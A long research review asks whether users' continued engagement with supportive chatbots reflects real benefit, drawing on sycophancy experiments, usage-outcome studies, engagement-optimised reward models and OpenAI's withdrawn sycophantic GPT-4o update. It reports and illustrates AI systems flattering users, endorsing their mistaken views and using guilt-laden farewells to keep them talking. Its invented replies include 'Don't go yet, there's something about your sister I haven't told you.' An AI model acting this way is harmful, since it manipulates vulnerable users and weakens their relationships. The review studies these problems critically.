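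Both roles made the replies more soothing than those written without instructions. The friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite, but these shifts were small, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The friend agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. People who were venting received more endorsement than people who asked for advice, perhaps because they had not asked for another opinion.

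Ordinary readers found endorsement hard to spot. The researchers asked 94 American adults to rate some of the replies, with about three raters per reply. By majority vote, they detected 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both identified. They also rated the friend and the therapist as about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. If users approve equally either way, training a chatbot on their approval does not steer it away from endorsing a mistaken view.

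The trained raters often disagreed about endorsement, so the 60% figure depends on the cases that were clear to both. Chi and colleagues also studied only single replies and did not track what happened to anyone who received one. Endorsement can be the right response, for instance to someone whose employer has cheated them. The study shows that comfort and endorsement can occur separately, but it does not measure how much harm endorsement does.

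### What sycophantic advice does to people

Experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, come closer to measuring harm. The researchers first tested 11 language models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where readers had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

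The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots for eight rounds. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the chatbots' instructions. One had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

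Participants who received the sycophantic replies were less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the live conversations. They were also more convinced they had been right. When participants wrote to the other person in an imagined dispute, 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

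Yet people preferred the sycophantic chatbot. In the live conversations, they rated its answers better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. On the seven-point scales, their intention to return was 0.61 points higher and their willingness to repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower. Every conversation had eight rounds, so longer conversations cannot explain this preference.

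This experiment bears directly on the comparison claim, that the version of a system people continue using more helps them more. The researchers randomly assigned people to two versions of a chatbot. People were more inclined to return to the sycophantic version, but it left them less inclined to mend a relationship. A developer who chose between the two by how inclined people were to return would have chosen the sycophantic version.

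The study had no neutral chatbot, which weakens that conclusion. Part of the difference in whether people intended to return may have come from their avoiding a chatbot that condemned them. The results on repair have the same problem, because the critical chatbot may have made people more willing to apologise than they would otherwise have been. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing comparison and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as agreement.

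The researchers also measured intentions minutes after the conversation, not whether anyone later returned or apologised. Less willingness to apologise isn't always a bad outcome. Forum readers had judged the person to be at fault in the imagined disputes, but the conflicts in the live conversations were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The results are still good evidence that people can prefer a chatbot for a quality that makes its advice worse, since the effect appeared in all three experiments.

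### Four replies that a log cannot tell apart

A chatbot's reply can make it hard for the user to leave, flatter the user, do both, or do neither. Suppose the woman tells a chatbot that she will never speak to her sister again, then says good night. The chatbot might send any of these invented replies.

| | Lets her go | Tries to keep her |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not flatter her** | "You're hurt, and you don't have to decide anything tonight. Sleep well." | "You're going already? I'll just be sitting here alone." |
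| **Flatters her** | "You were completely right, and you're far more mature than she is. Sleep well." | "Nobody sees people as clearly as you do. Don't go yet, there's something about your sister I haven't told you." |

The guilt-inducing farewell at the top right tries to keep her talking without flattering her or taking a side in the quarrel. The flattering answer at the bottom left ends the conversation, but she may wake up less willing to call her sister. A developer who checked only for flattery, or only for attempts to keep her talking, would miss one of these responses.

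We cannot tell from continuation alone which cell a reply belongs to. If the developer measures whether she sends another message, both replies on the right will probably score well, and the log will not show whether she answered out of curiosity, irritation or politeness. The two replies on the left will probably score equally badly, although one is sensible and the other might damage her relationship with her sister.

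Counting later visits creates a different problem. Experiments on sycophancy suggest that the flattering good night would make her more likely to come back than an honest one, while those on farewells suggest that the guilt-inducing reply might make her less likely to come back. The sensible reply at the top left might therefore get fewer immediate responses than the guilt-inducing reply and fewer return visits than the flattering one. This prediction combines separate studies, neither of which tracked real visits, but it shows why adding a second measure of continuation may not solve the problem.

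Flattery would also be hard to distinguish from real help by conversation length and return rate. A user who gets a useful answer may leave quickly and return the next time she has a problem, but a user who gets quick reassurance that she was right may do the same.

The table also shows why reducing sycophancy need not reduce the techniques that keep people talking. If a developer removed the flattery from the reply at the bottom right, it would still include "Don't go yet, there's something about your sister I haven't told you", which is much like the hint that produced the most extra messages in the farewell experiment. Removing every manipulative farewell would also leave the flattering advice unchanged.

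Real systems also differ in these respects separately. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. They classified user turns by the kind of vulnerability expressed and chatbot turns by the type of response, such as asking a follow-up question or agreeing with a belief. They then estimated how likely each system was to give each type of response.

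When users expressed inner distress, such as sadness with no outside cause, Replika was 22 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to ask a follow-up question, but 7 points less likely to agree with what the user believed. A developer who moved from Character.AI's pattern to Replika's would therefore reduce agreement but ask more questions, and those questions could prolong the conversation.

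The comparison is limited because the two groups of users differed and the Character.AI conversations involved many characters. A follow-up question is also not manipulative in itself. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that agreeing with users and keeping a conversation going are separate behaviors, which developers would have to measure and correct separately.

### Warmth and enjoyment in useful support

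People also stay with good support because it is warm and enjoyable. Clients who have a strong alliance with their therapist are less likely to drop out of therapy and tend to have better results. Few people would confide in a cold chatbot, and one that nobody wanted to use could not help anyone. A developer who treated every pleasant feature as a trick might remove the qualities that let people accept difficult advice.

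The research on sycophancy supports this reply's point about warmth. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied both the style and the content of the replies. A warm, informal style had no detectable effect on whether people thought they were right or on their willingness to repair the relationship, but taking their side affected both. In the study of Reddit posts, the therapist role produced replies that were more soothing than those produced with no role, but contained less endorsement. A chatbot can therefore be kind to someone without agreeing that everyone else is to blame.

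Enjoyment doesn't make continuation a valid measure of benefit. In the farewell experiments, people stayed longer after the hint without expecting to enjoy it more, so continuation is not even a reliable sign of enjoyment. And in the sycophancy experiments, people preferred the chatbot that left them less willing to make amends.

Chu and colleagues regard follow-up questions as helpful friction because they can lead a distressed user to examine a belief instead of having it confirmed. Over four weeks of repeated use, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer of these questions. Asking more might have both lengthened the conversations and helped the users, so a developer who penalised every reply that kept people talking could make the support worse.

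## Whether heavier chatbot use goes with better outcomes

If people who leave a supportive AI early usually do so because it didn't help, heavy users should end up better off than light users. But if people often stay out of loneliness or habit, heavy users may end up no better off, or worse off. Researchers can test these predictions by recording how much people use a system and later asking how they are doing.

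In studies so far, heavier users of programmes and chatbots built for mental health tend to improve slightly more than lighter users. People who use AI companions mainly for company tend to be worse off than other users, especially if they use them a lot. But in nearly all of these studies, people chose how much to use the system. The results therefore bear on the association claim, that users who continue are better off on average, but are weak evidence for the causal claim, that continuing makes them better off.

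### Online courses and apps for depression and anxiety

Before chatbots could hold an open-ended conversation, digital support usually meant a course of lessons and exercises on a website or app. *Assessing Patient Adherence to and Engagement With Digital Interventions for Depression* (2023) covers 94 studies of such programmes. Only 14 tested whether people who used a programme more also improved more, and nine of those found that they did on at least one outcome.

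Some of the differences were small. In a study of the E-couch website, people whose depression score fell by at least five points completed an average of 0.2 more activities per visit than people who improved less. Results also depended on when outcomes were measured. In a study of an app, people who recorded more of their thoughts became more stressed during the programme, and then less stressed between its end and the follow-up.

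Five of the 14 studies found no relation between use and improvement. In four of those five, the programme still improved at least one outcome more than the control condition did, so a programme can work without helping its heaviest users most.

A newer review, *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2025), found 28 studies from randomised trials that had tested whether app use was related to improvement, and pooled the 13 that reported enough data. The average correlation between use and improvement was 0.16 (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.21). If both follow a bell curve, someone who used an app more than the median user had about a 55% chance of improving more than the median user, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

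Even that correlation may be an overestimate. Seven other studies reported that the relation was not significant but gave no figure. When Linardon and colleagues counted each of these as zero, the correlation fell to 0.11. Across all 28 studies, researchers measured use in more than 40 ways and tested 89 relations between use and symptoms. Only 16 were significant, although all of those linked more use to more improvement. Many of the trials were small and could easily have missed a weak relation.

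The correlation with better outcomes was 0.19 for the number of activities people completed and 0.12 for the number of sessions. The difference is too small to be sure of, but it makes sense that finishing an exercise would be a better sign of benefit than opening the app. Few of these results come from chatbots, since only two of the trials included one.

Randomising the trials does not make the correlation causal, because researchers randomly assigned only who received an app, and recipients then decided how much to use it. Comparing heavy and light users within that group is no different from comparing them in an ordinary survey. Linardon and colleagues acknowledge that people may use an app more because they are benefiting from it, and call for trials that randomly assign people to different amounts of use.

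### Chatbots built for mental health

The best recent evidence on chatbots built for mental health support comes from two studies of Ash and one of Clare. Van Swearingen and colleagues followed ordinary Ash users for four weeks. Hull, Zhang and colleagues ran an earlier pilot with people who had at least moderate depression or anxiety, reported in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), and have since extended it to a year. Schäfer and colleagues studied Clare users for eight weeks. None of the three studies had a control group.

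| Study | People and follow-up | Measure of use | Outcome | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Swearingen and colleagues | 1,284 users, 4 weeks | Active days, sessions, minutes and messages | Sleep, life satisfaction, relationships, days out of the house | Days, sessions and minutes each explained 0.6% to 1.2% of the remaining variation; messages did not predict functioning |
| Hull and colleagues | 299 adults, up to 12 months | Days, minutes and words, combined into one score | Change in depression and anxiety over the same two weeks | More use went with larger falls in symptoms, among people who were improving |
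| Schäfer and colleagues | 348 active users, of whom 53 remained at week 4 and 21 at week 8 | Calls, minutes and messages | Alliance with Clare at week 4 | People who wrote more reported a weaker alliance (correlations of −0.28 to −0.36) |

The Ash figures are easier to judge in points than as percentages, which look negligible. Each extra active day went with 0.027 more points of life satisfaction at week four, on a scale from 0 to 10, after adjusting for the user's starting score. Someone active on 26 days would therefore score about half a point higher than someone active on six. That is about as much as the average user's life satisfaction rose over the four weeks, from 4.96 to 5.46. The difference between heavy and light users was therefore not trivial, but users varied so much that active days would be almost useless for predicting how any one person was doing.

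Van Swearingen and colleagues conclude that encouraging people to return regularly may help them more than encouraging long conversations. This recommendation assumes that returning regularly causes better outcomes, but their data show only an association. Participants also filled in the questionnaires inside the Ash app, and the analysis included only people who completed one at week four. It therefore left out anyone who had already stopped using the app for good, whether they had recovered or given up. The study compares heavy users with light users who remained, and can't show how either group compares with people who left. All four authors had worked for or received money from Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

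Hull and colleagues classed 57% of people in the pilot as not responding, 37% as improving and 6% as improving rapidly, based on how their symptoms changed. Within the two improving groups, people's symptoms fell further in the fortnights when they used Ash more. The researchers describe no such link for the majority who did not respond. Because they measured use and symptoms over the same fortnight, they could not tell which changed first. Using Ash may have improved people's mood, or feeling better may have given them the energy to use it.

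The pilot's long follow-up is more informative about continuation. Median use fell from about 51 messages a week in the first six weeks to 1.5 a week between week seven and month six, then to zero in the second half of the year, when only 35% of participants used Ash at all. Yet depression was 0.93 standard deviations below its starting level at week 10 and 0.98 below it at month 12.

A company that judged Ash by its number of active users would have recorded a steep decline over a year in which the average participant stayed better. The results do not prove that Ash caused a lasting benefit. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway, and not everyone answered the later questionnaires.

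Ash users who wrote more reported a stronger alliance with the chatbot, while Clare users who wrote more reported a weaker one. The Clare result comes from only 53 people, and the two studies differed in their questions about alliance. Still, the amount people write may not be a reliable sign of a good relationship, since some may write a lot because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them.

### Companions and general assistants

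On Character.AI, people talk to chatbots that play characters, such as a fictional hero, a mentor or a romantic partner. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 of its adult users in the United States, 237 of whom also shared their chats. The researchers measured how far the chatbots had become part of users' daily lives, which they call intensity, and asked six questions about well-being, including loneliness and life satisfaction. The study was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 as *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*.

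People who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being. But those who said their main reason was companionship reported lower well-being than other users (coefficient −0.48, confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25), and the gap was wider among people who used the chatbots intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. So even among users of the same product, the link between intensity and well-being depended on what people wanted from the chatbot.

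A company could not easily separate these groups by asking people why they use chatbots. Only 11.8% of users chose companionship as their main reason, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their relationship with the chatbots in their own words.

Because this was a single survey, it could not show whether companionship had made people unhappy or unhappy people had sought companionship. Most of the same team then followed Character.AI users for about a year. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 people at the start and 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. They used two linked equations, simplified here:

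later use = *a* × earlier use

later well-being = *b* × later use + *c* × earlier use + *d* × earlier well-being

The product *a* × *b* is the part of the association mediated by continued use, and *c* is the rest. For intensity, both were −0.03, but only *a* × *b* was statistically significant. The results were similar for companionship and for how much people disclosed. All of these figures are in standard deviations, so the differences are very small.

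The finding that sustained use goes with lower well-being rests on *b*, and the researchers measured later use and later well-being in the same questionnaire. Suppose a man's relationship ends in the eleventh month of the study. He feels miserable and starts talking to a companion every night. In the equations, his misery would appear as an effect of using the companion, although it came first.

The two parts add up to an association of about −0.06 between use at the start and well-being a year later. Even if this association were entirely causal, it is so small that a typical heavy user would barely notice the effect.

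The researchers also proposed that time with a companion replaces time with people. At the follow-up, heavier users did spend less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers measured in-person time only at the follow-up, so the man whose relationship ended would fit this pattern too, because he would have seen less of other people afterward with or without a chatbot.

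A trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), has a similar limitation. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice for four weeks, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Participants who talked more each day were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end. The trial can show the effects of the assigned formats and topics, but since participants chose how long to talk, it can't show that talking for longer made them lonelier.

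### Three other explanations

An association between use and well-being can arise in at least three ways even if using the system has no effect.

Lonelier people may use companions more. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, and they confided in the chatbots more. Such people have lower well-being on average whether or not they use a chatbot. Suppose a companion raises a lonely woman's well-being from 3 to 4 out of 10, while a sociable man who never uses one stays at 7. In a survey taken afterwards, she would score three points lower than him, even though the companion had helped her.

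Measuring people at the start solves part of this problem, since the researcher would see that she had gained a point and he had gained nothing. It does not account for what happens to them later, such as a bereavement or a new job.

People may also stay with a programme longer because they are getting better. Smith and colleagues point out that low motivation and poor concentration are core symptoms of many mental disorders, and that both make it harder to keep using a digital programme. Someone who starts an antidepressant in the second week of a six-exercise course may be able to concentrate again by the fourth week and finish the course. He would be recorded as having completed the course and recovered, and adjusting for his symptoms at the start would not correct for this, because he improved later. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing use in one fortnight with the change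 in symptoms over the next, though an improvement that had already begun could still increase use in the first fortnight and continue into the second.

Finally, people who are doing badly may drop out of the follow-up. In the Clare study, the 21 people who remained at week eight had improved by an average of 1.2 points on a 12-point scale of depression and anxiety, from 5.05 to 3.86. The 53 people who remained at week four had started at an average of 6.25. Comparing that starting average with the 3.86 at week eight would give a fall of 2.4 points, but half of that fall came from people with worse symptoms leaving. Schäfer and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing each person with their own earlier score, but they could not know what had happened to the people who left.

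People who skip the final questionnaire can make heavy use look either harmful or helpful when it is neither. Suppose a chatbot has 100 light users and 100 heavy users, and half of each group improve, so the amount of use makes no difference. If 30 of the light users who did not improve skip the questionnaire, 50 of the remaining 70 (71%) will have improved, compared with 50% of heavy users, and heavy use will look harmful. If the 30 missing light users are instead people who improved and lost interest, only 20 of the remaining 70 (29%) will have improved, and heavy use will look helpful.

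Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that people may leave Ash either because they are doing very badly or because they feel good enough not to need it, and both are plausible. In the Clare study, people with more distress used the chatbot less. If many of the missing users had recovered after only a little use, this could explain why the remaining heavy users seemed to do better than the remaining light users.

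In Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users, people with higher well-being at the start were less likely to complete the second survey. Each additional standard deviation of well-being was associated with about 27% lower odds of completing it. Heavy users were also less likely to return. The researchers used a statistical correction for these differences, but no correction can fully replace the missing answers. Many of the missing people had stopped using the recruitment website and may still have been talking to their companions every day.

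The designs differ in which of these explanations they can rule out.

| Design | Lonelier people use it more | Improving people use it more | People vanish from follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One survey | No | No | No |
| Two surveys, adjusted for starting scores | Partly | No | No |
| Use in one period compared with change in the next | Partly | Partly | No |
| Random assignment to more or less use | Yes | Yes | Only if few people are lost |

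### What happened when people stopped using AI

Researchers can reduce people's AI use more easily than they can increase it. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

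Before the trial, the two groups should have been equally lonely and equally likely to improve, apart from chance differences. Lonely people's tendency to use chatbots more would therefore not easily explain a difference that appeared afterwards.

People who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than people who stopped for a day, by 0.10 standard deviations. If loneliness follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the one-day group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the longer break had no effect. Two weeks after the trial ended, when people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The longer break had no detectable effect on mood or general well-being at either point.

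The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt more supported. The difference in the number of people they dealt with each day grew over the two weeks. When Zhao and colleagues asked how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the group described an improvement and another 42% described little or no change. Some had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. Only 7.7% mentioned doing this, so it may explain only part of the effect. Others said they had more free time or paid more attention to the people they were with.

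This is the most direct evidence on whether continuing makes people better off, and it suggests that it makes them worse off, at least for loneliness. But the trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, and the two-week group may have expected to feel more sociable. More people dropped out of the one-day group (74% finished) than the two-week group (86% finished), though Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this difference. About 19% of those who finished in the two-week group had broken the rules, which would probably make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

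A larger problem in applying the results to supportive AI is that participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. About 84% said productivity was their most frequent use, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. The researchers also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded people who relied on a chatbot for company.

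Stopping could have a larger or smaller effect on such a person. If she has friends she has been neglecting, she might call them. But if she talks to a chatbot at two in the morning because nobody else is awake, losing it might leave her with no one to talk to, unlike the participants who asked a colleague or a relative for help.

The trial also found that the amount of time people had been spending with AI each day made no difference to how much their loneliness changed when they stopped. If each hour with ChatGPT had replaced an hour with other people, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. People who had held their accounts for longer did benefit more, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking others. Daily use was similarly a poor guide to who was benefiting from Ash.

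### Why programmes and companions may give opposite results

Part of the difference probably comes from who uses each type of system heavily. Completing a course of exercises takes concentration and some belief that it will work, so people who persist were often already likely to recover. Talking to a companion chatbot takes little effort and appeals most to people who lack company. Heavy use would therefore tend to go with good health for the course and loneliness for the companion, even if neither system had any effect.

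The systems may also have different effects. A mental health programme can ask people to do things when they are not using it. In the pilot of Ash, Hull and colleagues found that the chatbot encouraged people to take up activities in 31.5% of the stretches of conversation they analysed, and to seek support from others in 7.8%. Participants' loneliness fell and their contact with other people improved over the study. Chatbot use and time with other people can increase together if a conversation ends with a plan to visit a friend, but an evening spent with a companion chatbot is more likely to replace time with other people.

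This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The Ash pilot had no control group, and the survey of Character.AI users could not establish that companion chatbots had kept them from seeing people. In the deactivation trial, giving up ChatGPT led people to see others more, even though ChatGPT was not built as a companion. The risk of a chatbot displacing human contact may therefore depend more on what people stop doing than on how its maker describes it.

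Studies of programmes usually measure depression or anxiety, while studies of companions more often measure loneliness and general well-being. In the deactivation trial, stopping AI use reduced loneliness but did not change mood. If the researchers had measured only mood, they would have concluded that the amount of AI use made no difference.

The type of system is only a rough guide to whether heavier use goes with better outcomes. On Character.AI, intensive use went with higher well-being overall, but use for companionship went with lower well-being. One person might spend an hour a day there writing an adventure story with a fictional pirate, while another spends an hour a day telling the same pirate about a divorce. If a developer pools their hours, the link it finds between use and well-being will depend mostly on how many users of each kind it has.

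## What happens when systems are trained to prolong use

Studies that compare heavy and light users examine a chatbot as it is, but training a chatbot to keep people talking changes its replies. The optimisation claim concerns whether continuation still tracks benefit after such training.

### A model of benefit and pull

Suppose the continuation score *C* of a reply has two parts:

*C* = *B* + *A*

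*B* is how much the reply benefits the user. *A* is its pull, meaning anything else that makes the user keep talking, such as flattery or an unfinished story. Zero is the average for each. If *B* and *A* follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, the expected benefit of a reply with score *c* is:

*c* × (var *B* + cov) / (var *B* + var *A* + 2 cov)

The variances (var) measure how much replies differ in benefit and in pull. The covariance (cov) is positive if more helpful replies tend to have more pull, and negative if they tend to have less.

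If benefit and pull vary equally and are unrelated, half of any gain in continuation is benefit. Now suppose the variance of benefit (*B*) is 1, the variance of pull (*A*) is 4 and their covariance is −1.2. That fraction becomes −0.2/2.6, or about −0.08, so replies that keep people talking are on average slightly worse for them.

A developer might apply this by generating four replies and sending the one with the highest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. This gives the following changes in benefit, measured in standard deviations.

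| Assumption (var *B* = 1) | Share of a gain in *C* that is benefit | Change in benefit | Change in pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| var *A* = 1, cov = 0 | 0.50 | +0.73 | +0.73 |
| var *A* = 4, cov = −1.2 | −0.08 | −0.13 | +1.79 |

Selection lowers benefit only if the covariance is below −var *B*. This requires that more helpful replies tend to have less pull, and that replies vary more in pull than in benefit. Both are plausible for supportive AI, given the experiments on farewells and sycophancy. But nobody has measured these variances for a real chatbot, so we can use the model to show that harm is possible but not to estimate how likely it is.

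The model also assumes that the developer can score replies without error, that training does not change the range of available replies, and that the same straight-line relation holds for extreme scores. The last assumption matters most because training selects for extreme scores.

Suppose instead that 99 replies in 100 have no pull, while the hundredth contains a hook that adds five points to its continuation score, where one point equals one standard deviation of benefit. In ordinary logs, benefit would explain 80% of the variation in continuation, so continuation would be an excellent proxy. Sending the reply with the highest continuation score out of 20 would raise benefit by about 1.5 points, because usually none of the 20 would have a hook. Choosing from 300 would raise it by only about 0.9, because at least one reply would almost always have a hook and would be chosen whether or not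 it helped. Checking the proxy on ordinary logs would not have revealed this problem.

### Rewarding replies that users answer

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company selected the app's replies to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, the researchers labelled a reply as engaging if the user answered it at all, so only the last reply in each conversation was labelled as not engaging. They trained a reward model to predict this label from the recent conversation. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

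With a reward model trained on 12 million examples, the average conversation was 51% longer than with the same chatbot and no reward model. Conversations also grew longer when the researchers used more training data or let the reward model choose from more candidate responses.

Irvine and colleagues then compared three reward models over 30 days, each with its own group of new users. The first predicted whether the user would reply. The second predicted whether the user would keep the chatbot's response instead of pressing the app's retry button, which replaces a response the user dislikes. The third predicted whether the user would both keep the response and reply to it. The table gives changes relative to having no reward model, so a 12.1% rise in retention would raise a 10% rate to about 11.2%.

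| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user replies | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

Selecting for continuation lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. The retry button may explain the difference, because people who press it are dissatisfied with a reply but stay in the conversation, and a label based only on whether they stay doesn't record their dissatisfaction.

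Irvine and colleagues wanted to entertain people, and longer conversations and more return visits are reasonable goals for that purpose. They showed that a developer can raise continuation with a simple method and data it already has, but they did not measure whether the people who stayed were better off.

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) examines how this kind of selection changes the replies. The researchers used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, and the messages users sent back. For each of several signals, they trained a classifier to predict which replies would produce it, then had BlenderBot write 20 candidates and kept the one with the highest score. Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and a language model checked them for undesirable qualities.

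| Signal | Lead in human preference (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | | 17.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| The user replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| The user wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| The user wrote at least five words and sounded joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

Selecting responses for whether the user would reply produced the highest share of controversial responses and did not increase human preference. Pang and colleagues suggest that such responses may provoke people into answering again. Choosing among the 20 candidates by the probability BlenderBot assigned them left the share of controversial responses at 16.0%, so the increase seems to come from selecting for user replies.

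The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per signal. If so, unfriendly replies rose by seven, which could easily be due to chance. Controversial replies rose by 15, which is borderline. The fall in controversial replies with the joy signal is less likely to be due to chance.

Joy is still not a good target for supportive AI. Someone who has just lost a parent is unlikely to answer even a kind and useful reply with joy, so a chatbot trained to elicit joy might learn to steer people away from talking about grief. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that reducing controversial messages could prevent discussion of serious matters, including everyday misfortunes.

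### Meta's character chatbots

A later project at Meta combined continuation with other signals on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve engagement, which the paper splits into breadth and depth. Breadth is how regularly people used the characters during a test, and depth is how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all.

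Nie and colleagues based the main reward on trained annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were. Another model predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes. They found user behaviour too noisy to serve as the main reward, so they used these predictions, along with predictions of thumbs-up reactions, only to select training examples.

Meta released eight of the versions after the public launch and compared each with its predecessor in a randomised seven-day test. Seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Version 12 was the exception. Depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed, even though, on conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than those of its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%.

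Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the chatbot too hard against the reward model, pushing it towards replies the reward model could not score reliably. They now keep this win rate below 65% and aim for about 60%.

Version 12 scored better on the reward model, which was a proxy for engagement, but did worse on engagement itself. Nie and colleagues found the problem because they also measured engagement directly. If engagement is a proxy for benefit, a model could likewise improve on engagement while benefiting users less. They assessed their models on engagement, safety and how well the models followed a character's instructions, so they would not have seen from these measures if users were becoming lonelier.

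A chatbot can be optimised for engagement without getting worse in other ways. Over the project, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But the researchers also trained the chatbot separately to follow these instructions, so the drop is not evidence that optimising for engagement helped.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

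OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not publish results for each change separately. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

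Because a thumbs-up measures approval, the training itself is only indirect evidence about continuation. But return visits did influence which version OpenAI released. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important yardstick by April 2025. OpenAI tested several candidates on some of its users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

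The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validate the user. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, and that the company released it anyway because people who had tried it responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI compared versions, released one that brought more people back, and then judged it harmful enough to withdraw. This is weaker evidence than a trial because OpenAI has not published a comparison of users' wellbeing under the different versions, and HH was in general use for only a few days. Many users complained about HH immediately, so the return rate might have fallen if OpenAI had kept it.

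### What developers say they aim for

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI rejected time spent as a measure of success but kept tracking whether users returned, reasoning that people who are really helped will come back and subscribe. It wrote that in many cases "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but did not specify a measure.

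Commercial targets can work against that position. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In an undated post about its business, OpenAI reports that its daily and weekly user numbers continue to set records.

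A target for daily users gives staff a reason to prefer a version like HH when they choose what to release, although the target is not a training reward and a company can meet it by attracting new customers. Meta's researchers are more open about optimising for engagement.

### When impulse and judgement disagree

Developers who use continuation as a target often assume that people's behaviour reveals what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens if that assumption is wrong, even for a company that cares only about its users. It compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

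In their model, a person on a social media site has an impulsive self and a considered self. The considered self decides whether to visit at all, based on an accurate idea of how visits usually go. Once there, the person sees one item after another. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self, while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
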